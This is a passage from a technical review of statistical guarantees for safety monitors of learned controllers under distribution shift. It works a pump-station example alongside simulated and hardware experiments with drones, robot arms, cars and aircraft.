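The guarantees so far apply only while new episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones, a condition that will eventually fail at a pump station. An unrecorded season, ageing equipment or a retrained controller can each change the data. As a pump wears, a reading that once indicated trouble may even become normal.

The monitor also changes the data. When it raises an alarm, the level switch takes over, so nobody finds out whether the episode would have ended badly. This makes justified alarms hard to tell from false ones, although missed failures still show up as damage.

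Suppose the company recalibrates its threshold every month for a 1% false-alarm rate, using only the hours in which the monitor raised no alarm. Those records lack the most unusual 1% of normal hours, so the new threshold also flags 1% of the remaining hours. After twelve such calibrations the false-alarm rate is $1-0.99^{12}$, or 11.4%, although nothing in the plant has changed. Including the hours that triggered alarms would avoid this, but the engineers would have to decide which of them were normal.

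### A bound with a term nobody can measure

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on a classifier's error under new conditions. For every detector $f$ in a family,

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(f) \le \text{error}_{\text{old}}(f) + D + \lambda.$$

The rate at which two detectors in the family disagree can differ between the old and the new conditions, and $D$ is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single detector in the family can achieve.

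The proof compares $f$ with the detector $g$ that achieves $\lambda$. Under the new conditions, $f$'s error rate is at most $g$'s error rate plus the share of episodes on which they disagree. That share is at most $D$ higher than under the old conditions, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding the terms gives the bound.

An operator can estimate $D$ without labels, because checking whether two detectors disagree does not require knowing which is right. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For the nine-feature linear rule, even with 5,000 hours of old data and 5,000 hours of new data, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 0.78.

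$\lambda$ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, however much there is. Suppose a high motor current indicated a blockage in the old pump, but a low current indicates one in the new pump. If high and low currents are equally common in both pumps, the readings have the same distribution and $D$ is zero. But a rule that was always right for the old pump is always wrong for the new one, and $\lambda$ is 100%.

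Failures at a real pump station are much rarer than in this example, which makes $\lambda$ misleadingly small. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a total error of only 0.02% before and after the change, so $\lambda$ is at most 0.05%. The bound on total error can then be very low even for a monitor that misses every failure. If the company applies the bound to abnormal episodes alone, $\lambda$ is zero, since a monitor that always raises an alarm misses none of them. But $D$ then compares old abnormal episodes with new ones, and the company gets only two new ones a year.

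### Reweighting the old episodes

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal calibration to covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. Each recorded episode gets a weight equal to its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. The monitor then ranks a new score by adding up weights instead of counting episodes. If the weights are correct, the averaged guarantee holds under the new conditions.

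Suppose 12 of the 60 abnormal episodes happened during heatwaves, and the company expects heatwaves to account for 60% of future episodes instead of 20%. Each heatwave episode then gets a weight of 3, and each of the others a weight of 0.5. Unequal weights reduce precision. The usual formula, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives an effective sample size of 30. If the detector misses none of the 60 episodes, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 9.5%, rather than the 4.9% that equal weights would give.

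In practice the engineers have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a reading a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 3. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that such estimates can weaken the guarantee. The estimates are probably worst for readings that resemble a failure, which matter most here, because few hours of operation produce them. Weighting also can't make up for a summer missing from the old data, because there are no summer readings to reweight. The engineers can check whether the inputs have shifted, but they need new labelled failures to check whether the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same.

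A cruder method needs only an upper limit on the weights. If the share of each kind of abnormal episode grows at most fivefold, so does the miss rate, and its 4.9% limit becomes about 24%. Keeping the limit at 5% after the shift would require a limit of 1% before the shift, which takes 299 test episodes without a miss, or about 150 years of records.

The factor of five is also hard to confirm. Under it, a kind of fault that made up 2% of past episodes could make up at most 10% of future ones. Ten new abnormal episodes occur in five years, and even if none is of that kind, its share could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

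### Guarantees for the worst nearby distribution

Another option is to limit the overall distance between the old and new distributions. The distributions within this limit form a ball around the old one, with the limit as its radius. A distributionally robust guarantee holds for every distribution in the ball.

If the radius $\rho$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, the new miss rate $m'$ has to satisfy

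$$m'\ln\frac{m'}{m}+(1-m')\ln\frac{1-m'}{1-m}\le\rho,$$

where $m$ is the old miss rate. The next table gives the largest new miss rate under several assumptions, starting from the 4.9% limit.

| Assumed limit on the shift in abnormal episodes | Limit on the new miss rate |
|---|---|
| No shift | 4.9% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 | 8.2% |
| No kind more than twice as likely | 9.7% |
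| No event's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points | 14.9% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.1 | 17% |
| No kind more than five times as likely | 24% |

A modest change in the data can produce a divergence of 0.1. If one feature has a normal distribution, moving its mean by 0.45 standard deviations is enough. After five years the company could compare the average of the ten new abnormal episodes with that of the old 60, but the difference would have a standard error of 0.34 standard deviations. The company could not reliably tell such a shift from no shift, even in a single feature. The radius is therefore an engineering judgement, and the guarantee depends on it.

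Calibration data are less scarce for a monitor that checks predictions of the plant's behaviour, because normal operation supplies the calibration runs. In 2023, Yiqi Zhao and colleagues developed a robust version for requirements written in signal temporal logic. A predictor forecasts the plant's path, and calibration puts a margin around the forecast. The monitor raises an alarm if any path within the margin would violate the requirement.

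To allow for a shift, the engineers widen the margin. Suppose they want the true path to stay within it in 95% of runs for every distribution within a divergence of 0.1 of the old one. By the formula above, the margin must cover 99.7% of runs under the old conditions. That takes about 370 calibration runs, compared with 19 if nothing shifts. A plant can supply 370 normal runs, but the engineers still have to choose the radius, set to 0.1 here.

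In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a related shield on a learned throttle controller in an F-16 simulator. The shield predicts airspeed and overrides the controller if the aircraft might violate the requirement. They calibrated it on undisturbed flights, then changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and moved the target speed in mid-flight. The aircraft met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs with the shield, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 12 with no shield.

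If the two shields were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the conformal one about one time in eleven. The experiment is encouraging, but no theorem covers the disturbed flights. Beirami and Islam call the result a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but they treat the wider margin as optional, give no radius and calibrate the one-step prediction for an error rate of 30%.

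PAC-Bayes bounds have a robust version as well. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, measure distance by how far one would have to move the data, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one (the Wasserstein distance). For a controller drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, their bound has the form

$$\text{cost}_{\text{new}}(Q)\le\text{sample cost}(Q)+\rho L(Q)+\text{complexity term}.$$

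Here $L(Q)$ is the controllers' average sensitivity, meaning how much the cost can rise per unit of change in the disturbances. A less sensitive controller has a smaller penalty, and the method looks for one that balances sensitivity against performance.

Herceg and Antunes tested this on a simulated system with a position and a velocity. Without the extra term, the shifted cost exceeded the bound at every sample size. With a radius of 0.08, the bound held and the resulting controller also performed better. Each disturbance was a vector of 22 numbers with a typical length of 0.094, so a radius of 0.08 allows a large shift. However, they set the radius first and then selected a test shift within it. An operator would face a shift of unknown size and have to choose a radius that covers it.

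The bound limits a controller's cost but doesn't directly limit misses. The cost changes gradually with the disturbance, while a tiny change in the readings can push a score across the alarm threshold. The company could address this by testing for a safety margin. Suppose all 60 abnormal episodes clear the threshold by at least 2 units, a margin chosen before the test, and the new conditions move episodes by 0.1 units on average. An episode with that margin has to move at least 2 units to become a miss, and at most 5% of episodes can move that far. The miss rate is then at most 9.9%.

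The engineers can use their records to check the margin but not the average movement, because halving the error of an estimated Wasserstein distance in nine dimensions can take about 500 times as many episodes.

### Thresholds that adapt

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that may shift in any way at all. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give its update rule as

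$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\gamma(\alpha-e_k).$$

For a monitor, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_k$ is the level used to set the threshold for abnormal episode $k$, and $e_k$ is 1 if the monitor misses that episode and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which makes the monitor more sensitive, and each catch raises the level slightly. If the level falls to zero or below, the monitor always raises an alarm.

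Adding up the updates over $T$ episodes gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}e_k=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The average miss rate therefore approaches the target without any assumption about how the data shift, but the rule needs feedback after every episode on whether the monitor missed it.

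This guarantee would work poorly at the pump station. With a target of 5% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, one miss lowers the level from 5% to 0.25%. If the monitor also misses the next abnormal episode, the level falls to −4.5%, and the monitor then raises an alarm continuously until 19 more abnormal episodes have passed, which takes more than nine years at two a year. The average recovers, but the level switch runs the pumps for that whole period, and the rule does nothing to prevent the first miss.

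Applying the rule to hourly pressure predictions would give much faster feedback. But a 5% target allows the pressure to leave its predicted range in 438 hours a year, and both of the year's failures could fall in those hours, because the target limits only the long-run average error rate and not when the errors happen.

Wu and colleagues object that the standard rule also reacts to a near miss and a catastrophe in the same way. They replace $e_k$ with

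$$L_k=e_k(1+\beta c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of violating a safety limit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much the cost counts. A costly violation then makes the controller much more cautious. In the long run, violations occur in at most a share $\alpha$ of time steps, and their average cost is at most $\alpha/\beta$. The proof assumes that the controller can always find a command that keeps the required margin. Wu and colleagues argue that a backup action such as emergency braking ensures this, so the guarantee depends on a sound fallback.

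They compared the two rules in four simulations of 10,000 steps each. On a task with a car on a hill and a 10% target, the cost-aware rule cut violations from 6.0% to 1.5% of steps and the average cost by about four-fifths, but task performance was somewhat worse. In another simulation, the system's behaviour changed partway through. The system left the safe region under both rules, but the cost-aware rule brought it back after one violation, while there were ten violations under the standard rule over the same period.

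Faster recovery is valuable when violations are frequent and survivable. For rare, severe failures, the new guarantee still holds only on average. Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 to its worst failure and wants fewer than one such failure a year on average. With hourly steps and $\alpha$ at 10%, $\beta$ must be at least 876. A single such failure then lowers the level so far that it takes about a year without errors to recover, and the controller must keep its widest safety margin for nearly all of that year.

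### Tests that signal rising risk

Instead of adjusting the threshold, an operator can test continuously whether the monitor's error rate has passed a limit. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a test as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after $t$ results the wealth is

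$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the loss on result $i$ (1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the risk never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The test signals a violation when it does. The guarantee needs no assumption about the type of shift and holds however long the test runs.

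The guarantee limits false signals, but an operator also needs to know how quickly the test detects a real problem. Suppose the pump company tests for a miss rate above 5% with $\delta$ at 5%, so the test signals when the wealth reaches 20. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 4 after each miss and by 0.84 after each catch. The wealth then takes about 21 abnormal episodes on average to reach 20, or nearly eleven years. Even if the monitor misses half of the abnormal episodes, the test needs about two years. The test is fast enough to be useful for false alarms, because it would detect a rise from 1% to 2% of normal hours after about a month.

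Those delays assume that the company knew the size of the rise and bet accordingly from the start. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay is longer if the shift comes late, because the test first has to overcome the evidence from the good years. Setting the bets from recent results alone speeds up detection but gives misleading evidence more influence.

The limit also applies to the risk given everything observed so far. False alarms tend to come in runs, so the chance of another may be well above 1% just after one occurs, even if the long-run rate is not. A test on consecutive hours could then signal a violation that the company would not consider one.

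Timans and colleagues tried their betting test on about 12,000 recordings of a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. They had trained a model to predict the compressor's condition using data from its healthy state, so the predictions got worse as the wear progressed. A simple running average of the errors sometimes signalled a violation before there was one. Among the methods that guarantee a limit on such false alarms, the betting test detected violations soonest.

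The test needs a label after every decision. The turbine data provided one because they included the compressor's true condition at every step. At the pump station, the fallback hides the outcome after each alarm, so those labels are missing. Engineers could review the alarms with a simulator and judge which were justified, but with about 88 false alarms and two failures a year, a few wrong judgements would greatly change the estimated miss rate. Timans and colleagues list several approaches that need no labels, but each requires an additional assumption about the shift.

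### When a new controller changes the data

Engineers at least know when they replace a controller, and they can try the new one in a simulator first. The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues contains an example of how badly the replacement can go wrong if engineers calibrate on the old controller's runs.

In the example, a quantity such as a tank level must stay above zero. The engineers' model predicts that positive commands raise the level, but in the real system they lower it. The old controller always sends the same negative command, so the level rises and every run is safe. From these runs, the engineers compute a margin that covers the model's error in 90% of cases, then build a new controller that allows for errors of that size. The new controller sends positive commands because, according to the model, they are needed to stay safe. In every run, the level falls below zero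 and the model's error exceeds the margin.

The example is contrived, and a margin more than four times the size of the old controller's command would probably have made a careful engineer suspicious. The calibration was correct, but its guarantee did not apply to the new controller.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, carry the guarantee from one controller to the next by adding an allowance for the change. The engineers run the current controller many times and find the margin $q$ that covers the prediction error in the required share of runs. They then choose the next margin so that

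$$r_{\text{new}}\ge q+L\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert,$$

where the norm is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands and $L$ limits how much the prediction error can grow per unit of difference. There is a circularity, since the new controller depends on the new margin and the margin depends on the controller. A computer can search for a margin that satisfies the inequality. If the commands change smoothly with the margin, there is also a formula. Write $\kappa$ for the largest change in prediction error per unit change in the margin. When $\kappa<1$ and $q$ is below the current margin $r$,

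$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

In one simulation, a drone flew among five others with a starting margin of 8 metres. The first runs gave a $q$ of 1.31 metres, and with $\kappa$ at 0.6 the next margin was 3.82 metres. After five updates the margin was about 1 metre. Cutting it straight to 1.31 metres would have ignored how the other drones might react to a closer flight path.

In the drone simulation, plain recalibration also kept every flight safe, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the change. In the other simulation, a car drove near a pedestrian who moved away from it. With plain recalibration, the pedestrian left the predicted zone in almost every run after the early updates, and coverage recovered only once the margin had settled. With the allowance, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target throughout. Plain recalibration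 is therefore sometimes good enough, but engineers would need to know beforehand how strongly the surroundings react.

The guarantee for each new controller holds with high confidence for the particular calibration runs used. This is the stronger kind of conformal guarantee, but it requires a lot of data. The researchers used 1,000 fresh runs per update for the car and 200 for the drone. At 95% confidence, their formula needs at least 150 runs to give a usable margin for a 10% failure rate, and at least 600 for 5%. If the pump company counts each day as a run, it would have to operate every version of its controller for five to twenty months before the next update.

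The sensitivity $L$ is harder to obtain. The researchers derive it from limits on how sharply the plant responds to its state and commands, and the result can grow exponentially with the length of a run. The 2026 paper lets engineers estimate it from data instead, which adds a further chance of error. The 2025 method needs a first controller that is known to be safe, while the 2026 method can start from an unsafe one, and its guarantee holds from the first update onwards.

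The company could use the same idea to adapt a monitor's threshold to a new controller. If the new controller shifts an abnormal episode's score toward normal by at most some amount, the company can make the threshold stricter by that amount. This preserves its limit on the miss rate for the same faults but causes more false alarms. The engineers could estimate the amount by simulating both controllers with the same faults, provided the simulator reproduces them well.

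A stricter threshold also transfers control of the pumps to the level switch more often, so it counts as a change of controller under the theorem and needs its own allowance. None of these allowances covers pump wear between updates, because the proofs assume that the plant stays the same.

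## Experiments: monitors of learned controllers in simulation and on hardware

With only 60 abnormal episodes, most of the bounds in the theory sections are too loose to be useful. Robotics researchers avoid this problem by simulating thousands of failures, and some have then tested the finished monitor on a real machine. Their experiments show how tight a bound can be when failures are plentiful.

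### Predicting a drone's crashes

In 2022 Farid and colleagues trained a neural network to monitor another network, the controller, which flies a small drone past obstacles, and to predict when the drone will crash. The controller takes a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, and selects one of several fixed flight paths. The monitor receives twenty images a second and bases each prediction on the latest four. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so the alarm has to come at least ten images before the collision.

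Each flight counts as one example. The monitor makes an error if it raises no alarm before a crash, or if it raises even one during a safe flight.

For each of two settings, the team generated 10,000 simulated courses to train the prior distribution over monitors and another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the bound. In the standard setting, the simulator placed obstacles at random, and the controller crashed on 25.3% of courses. In the other, the simulator also hid extra obstacles behind the first ones, and the crash rate rose to 51.4%.

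The upper bound on the monitor's total error was 12.8% in the standard setting and 15.4% with hidden obstacles. The errors on new simulated courses were 10.1% and 12.5%, so both bounds held and were within three percentage points of the actual error. The pump company could not have gotten bounds nearly this tight from its records.

### A separate bound on misses

Total error is a reasonable target for this drone only because it crashes so often. Farid and colleagues give an example of a robot whose monitor has access to only one of two relevant quantities. When 12.5% of runs or fewer end in failure, the monitor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm.

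They therefore prove a class-conditional bound, in which the designer chooses how much misses and false alarms count. If only misses count and failures are the rarer outcome, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{miss rate}(Q)\le\text{sample miss rate}(Q)+\frac53\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\ln(2/\delta)}{Np}}+\frac1p\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, failed or not, and $p$ is a cautious estimate of the share that fail. The last square root is the ordinary PAC-Bayes term. The bound includes $p$ because the denominator of the sample miss rate, the number of failures, is random.

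Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of failures is enough for a given confidence level, however rare failures are. This is true of the middle term, where $Np$ is the number of failures, but the last term grows as failures become rarer, even if their number stays the same. For the pump company, with 60 abnormal episodes among 5,060 and a divergence of 5, the middle term is 0.41 and the last is 3.0, so the bound is vacuous.

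The company would get a tighter bound by applying the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to its 60 abnormal episodes alone, which adds only 0.30 to the sample miss rate. The same approach would have tightened the bound for the drone. With a divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, the class-conditional bound adds about 0.16 to the miss rate in the standard setting, while the ordinary bound on the crashes alone adds 0.05.

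### Thirty flights and ninety grasps

The team then flew the real drone 15 times in each setting. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer rendered the depth images an onboard camera would have taken. Whenever an alarm stopped a flight, the team repeated the flight without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The repeat flights revealed outcomes that the fallback would have hidden, but a water company can't use this method, because it can't repeat an hour of operation under the same conditions.

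The second machine was a robot arm that had to pick up one of three mugs, guided by a camera on its wrist. An attempt failed if the arm did not lift the mug, or if the gripper pressed on it too hard before the grasp. The researchers saved the controller at three stages of training. The three versions failed in about 12%, in 22% and in nearly half of simulated attempts. For each version, the researchers used 5,000 simulated scenes for the prior and 5,000 for the bound. They then made 30 attempts per version with 18 real mugs.

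The last column of the table gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, calculated from the hardware trials alone with the exact binomial method.

| Test | Bound on total error | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware | Failures caught on hardware | Limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 2 of 2 | 78% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 28% |
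| Arm, best controller | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Arm, middle controller | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 6 of 7 | 52% |
| Arm, worst controller | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 11 of 12 | 34% |

Farid and colleagues write that the drone flights validate the bounds and that the drone never crashed because of a missed failure. Both claims rest on very little evidence. In the standard setting, the controller would have crashed only twice, and a monitor that misses three out of four crashes would still have a 6% chance of catching both. The total error is not much better established, because one error in 15 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, more than twice the bound.

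With the arm's middle controller, the observed error of 13.3% slightly exceeded the bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials or differences between simulated and real camera images could be responsible. The small number of trials is enough to explain the excess, since four or more errors in 30 attempts would occur 56% of the time even if the true error rate were exactly 13.0%. Thirty trials are too few to distinguish a bound that holds from one that fails by a few percentage points.

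The PAC-Bayes bound also does not cover the flights, because the team used one monitor with fixed weights per setting. The arm trials used random draws from the posterior, as the bound requires.

### Unusual inputs without failures

Farid and colleagues' monitor is trained on failures. A monitor trained on normal operation can only flag unusual inputs, and several experiments have measured how often those inputs are harmless.

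Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then tested it under different combinations of gravity, pole length and pole mass, averaging 100 simulated runs for each. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre for 20 steps. For many combinations, the motion became very improbable under the training data while the safety margin stayed high. The controller performed well when the pole's mass changed, but tended to do worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths. A detector based on probability would have raised alarms in all these cases without showing which changes affected safety.

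In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos monitored a network that steers a simulated car directly from camera images. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to lure the car off its path. The detector made no errors in detecting attacks and flagged all 105 attacked runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The other 36 alarms were false if the detector is judged as a predictor of crashes.

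One remedy is to ignore the parts of an input that do not affect the controller. In one normal run, the detector's network reproduced a speed-limit sign badly, which raised the anomaly score even though the sign was irrelevant to the controller's task. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) therefore weight each part of the image by its influence on the controller's output. For a pump, this weighting would discount an odd reading from a sensor that the controller barely uses. It would not help prevent a false alarm when the controller uses an unusual reading and handles it well.

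### Waiting for performance to drop

Another remedy is to look at performance instead of inputs. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, first train a controller with a PAC-Bayes bound $B$ on its average cost, where the cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. They then run the controller under the new conditions $n$ times and record the average cost $\bar c$. They declare a harmful shift if

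$$\bar c-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}>B.$$

If $B$ fails with probability at most $\delta$, the probability of a false declaration is at most $\delta+\delta'$. A symmetric test can declare that conditions are no worse than before. If neither test succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

In simulated drone flights, the researchers compared the performance test with two standard detectors that look at the controller's output. They chose a new arrangement of obstacles that left the average cost almost unchanged, and gave every detector many sets of ten flights. The standard detectors declared a shift in 100% and 98.6% of the sets, and the performance test in 0.1%. The performance test therefore raised far fewer false alarms, but it was worse than the standard detectors at detecting small harmful shifts.

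The hardware tests show the same trade-off. In ten flights through a course with narrower gaps, the drone did worse, but the test reached only 81% confidence, short of the 95% required to declare a shift. With a fan blowing at about 5 metres per second, the test declared a shift. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so a detector based on the controller's output could not have detected it.

A robot arm trained to grasp mugs had a proved failure rate of at most 10%. When the researchers gave it bowls, the test detected a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. The test is this quick only when nearly every attempt fails. With ten attempts, six must fail before the formula above gives 95% confidence. The number is this high largely because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, and an exact binomial test would need only four failures.

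The test's main drawback is that it can react only after the controller has performed badly. It therefore can't protect against a single severe failure, though it could help detect slow deterioration. Suppose the pump company scores each day by the share of time that pressure was outside its preferred range. If the average rises to 0.1 above the proved bound, the test needs about 160 days to confirm it, provided the days are independent. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of actual ones, which would avoid the wait but make the test depend on the predictor.

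### From a calibrated score to an alarm

Conformal methods do not need a bound on the controller's cost, but their guarantee often applies to something other than the final alarm. One example is Cai and Koutsoukos' second experiment from 2020, in which a network estimates the distance to a stationary car from camera images and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applies the brakes. Rain in the simulator affects only the camera images. In one run with heavy rain, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

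The researchers compared two detectors, both trained on images with little or no rain. The first reconstructs each image and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The second maps normal images close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as its score. Both convert their scores into conformal p-values by ranking them against the scores of 2,040 calibration images. They then combine several p-values into one statistic and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

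In 200 simulated episodes, neither detector missed any of the 92 with heavy rain. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes, and their average delay was between 0.6 and 1 second. Detecting all 92 would limit the miss rate to 3.2% with 95% confidence if the thresholds had been chosen without using these episodes. But Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for a short average delay, and they mention no separate episodes for this search. Allowing for the 12 settings they report raises the limit to 5.8%, and any others they tried would raise it further.

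With no false alarms in 108 episodes, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 2.7% of episodes. A typical episode lasts seven seconds, so a monitor that runs continuously could raise up to about 14 false alarms an hour at that limit.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms for a single image, but the alarm depends on many images, so the guarantee does not give a better figure. Theory would cover the combined statistic if the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 2020 paper claimed this for the first detector, which generates several versions of each image and computes a p-value for each. In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos stated that these conditions do not hold, because the versions all derive from the image under test and do not come from the same source as the calibration images.

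The second detector uses successive video frames, which are dependent, and its results show how much this matters. In one setting it combined 20 frames and raised an alarm when the logarithm of the statistic passed 16. It raised one false alarm in all the normal episodes, roughly 15,000 frames, although the chance of any would have been below 0.2% if the p-values had been independent and uniformly distributed. The measured false-alarm rate may still be good enough in practice, but it is not a proved limit.

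### A guarantee that held while the monitor missed crashes

In 2025 Lin and colleagues tested adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its threshold after each error, on two simulated cars with learned controllers. A small racing car drove round a square of corridors, steering by 21 laser distance readings. The researchers then removed some readings or added noise. A second car had trained on a track with one other vehicle and was tested with up to five. In both cases a neural network predicted the next five positions, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle, minus a conformal margin, fell below the safety limit.

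In each cell below, the first figure is the share of upcoming violations that the monitor detected, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Margin around the prediction | Five laser readings missing | Strong noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust, with a fixed radius | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
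| Adaptive | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with a retrained predictor | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With five readings missing, the adaptive margin caught barely half of the violations. Lin and colleagues found that it still covered the prediction error about as often as its guarantee requires, which is 90% of time steps on average. Because the guarantee only concerns the average, the permitted errors could fall just before the violations, as with the pump company's hourly predictions.

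The guarantee is also weak for short runs. With this experiment's settings, it allows coverage over $T$ steps to fall short of 90% by up to $21/T$. A run in the corridors lasted at most 200 steps, so the proved coverage for one run was at most about 79%.

Retraining the predictor raised the share of violations caught to 94%. The researchers collected runs with large errors under the new condition and fitted an additional predictor to them. When readings were missing, they gave 80% of the weight to runs that ended in a crash. To do the same, an operator would need data from failures under the new condition, which it lacks.

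The robust margin allows for shifts only up to a chosen radius, measured as the largest change in any event's probability. The method required a radius below 10 percentage points, and the researchers chose 8 for the small car and 3 for the other car. The estimated shift was above 10 points in every setting, so the guarantee did not apply. In all three conditions in the table, the monitor with this margin caught fewer violations than one with no margin.

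The share of correct alarms would be much lower at a pump station, because it depends on how common failures are, and these cars failed often. With two real events and 88 false alarms a year, only about 2% of the pump company's alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught both events.

### Fifty unsafe flights

The experiment whose amount of data is closest to the pump company's has no learned controller. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for test pilots who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The simulated pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second and then the other, and a run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The researchers drew the aircraft's parameters at random until they had 50 unsafe runs.

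The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then checks whether the prediction is closer to recorded unsafe states or to safe ones. A conformal threshold sets the miss rate, much as in Luo and colleagues' method. Over ten data sets of 50 unsafe runs each and 500 test runs, the average miss rate stayed below its target. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so the pilot would have almost no time left to act.

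Feldman and colleagues also tried other scores with the same calibration. A score that used only the predicted sideways acceleration, the quantity the safety limit refers to, raised fewer false alarms than the general method. Scores without a prediction raised more. An engineer who can write down the safety limit should therefore probably build the score around it. The general method is for cases where nobody can write down the limit, or where checking it takes too long during operation.

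The guarantee is again only an average over data sets. With 50 unsafe runs and a 5% target, the method leaves one run uncaught. If the threshold came from a separate calibration set, there would be a 28% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. Feldman and colleagues save data by using the same 50 runs for the comparison and the threshold. The formula behind the 28% does not cover that case, so the true chance could be higher.

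### From a simulator to a plant

In the simulated tests of the drone, the arm and the aircraft, the same simulator produced both the data used to compute the guarantee and the runs used to test it. The runs were independent and came from a fixed distribution because the researchers had built the simulator that way. Under these conditions, the theorems already establish how often the guarantees hold. The tests can still check the software and measure how loose the bounds are, but they can't show that a real plant satisfies the theorems' assumptions.

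Hardware trials can test this if there are enough of them, but the team made only 15 flights. If the real drone's error rate were 10.1%, as in simulation, they would need about 400 flights for an even chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the bound of 12.8%.

A better simulator reduces the need for such trials. Farid and colleagues recorded flight paths on the real drone and replayed them in the simulation, so that the simulated drone moved like the real one. A water company could do the same with records of how its pumps respond to speed commands. But it could not record a failure that has never happened, so it could simulate only the kinds of failure its engineers had thought of.

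The machines in these experiments also start fresh on each run, on a new obstacle course or with new mugs. A pump station runs continuously, and what the controller did an hour ago affects the level in the tank now. Runs that begin from a random state in a simulator are independent, but they leave out failures that build up over weeks.

Rare failures make these guarantees harder to obtain. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers failed often, and that a controller with a 99.9% success rate may require a very large number of training runs. In 10,000 simulated runs, such a controller would fail about ten times, and a frozen monitor that caught all ten could still have a miss rate of 26%. The 10,000 courses behind the standard drone bound contained about 2,500 crashes. At two abnormal hours a year, the pump company would have to simulate about 11 million hours of operation to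 collect 2,500 abnormal hours. This might be feasible with a fast simulator, but the resulting limit on the miss rate would apply only to simulated failures.

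## Observational evidence: test plants and operating infrastructure

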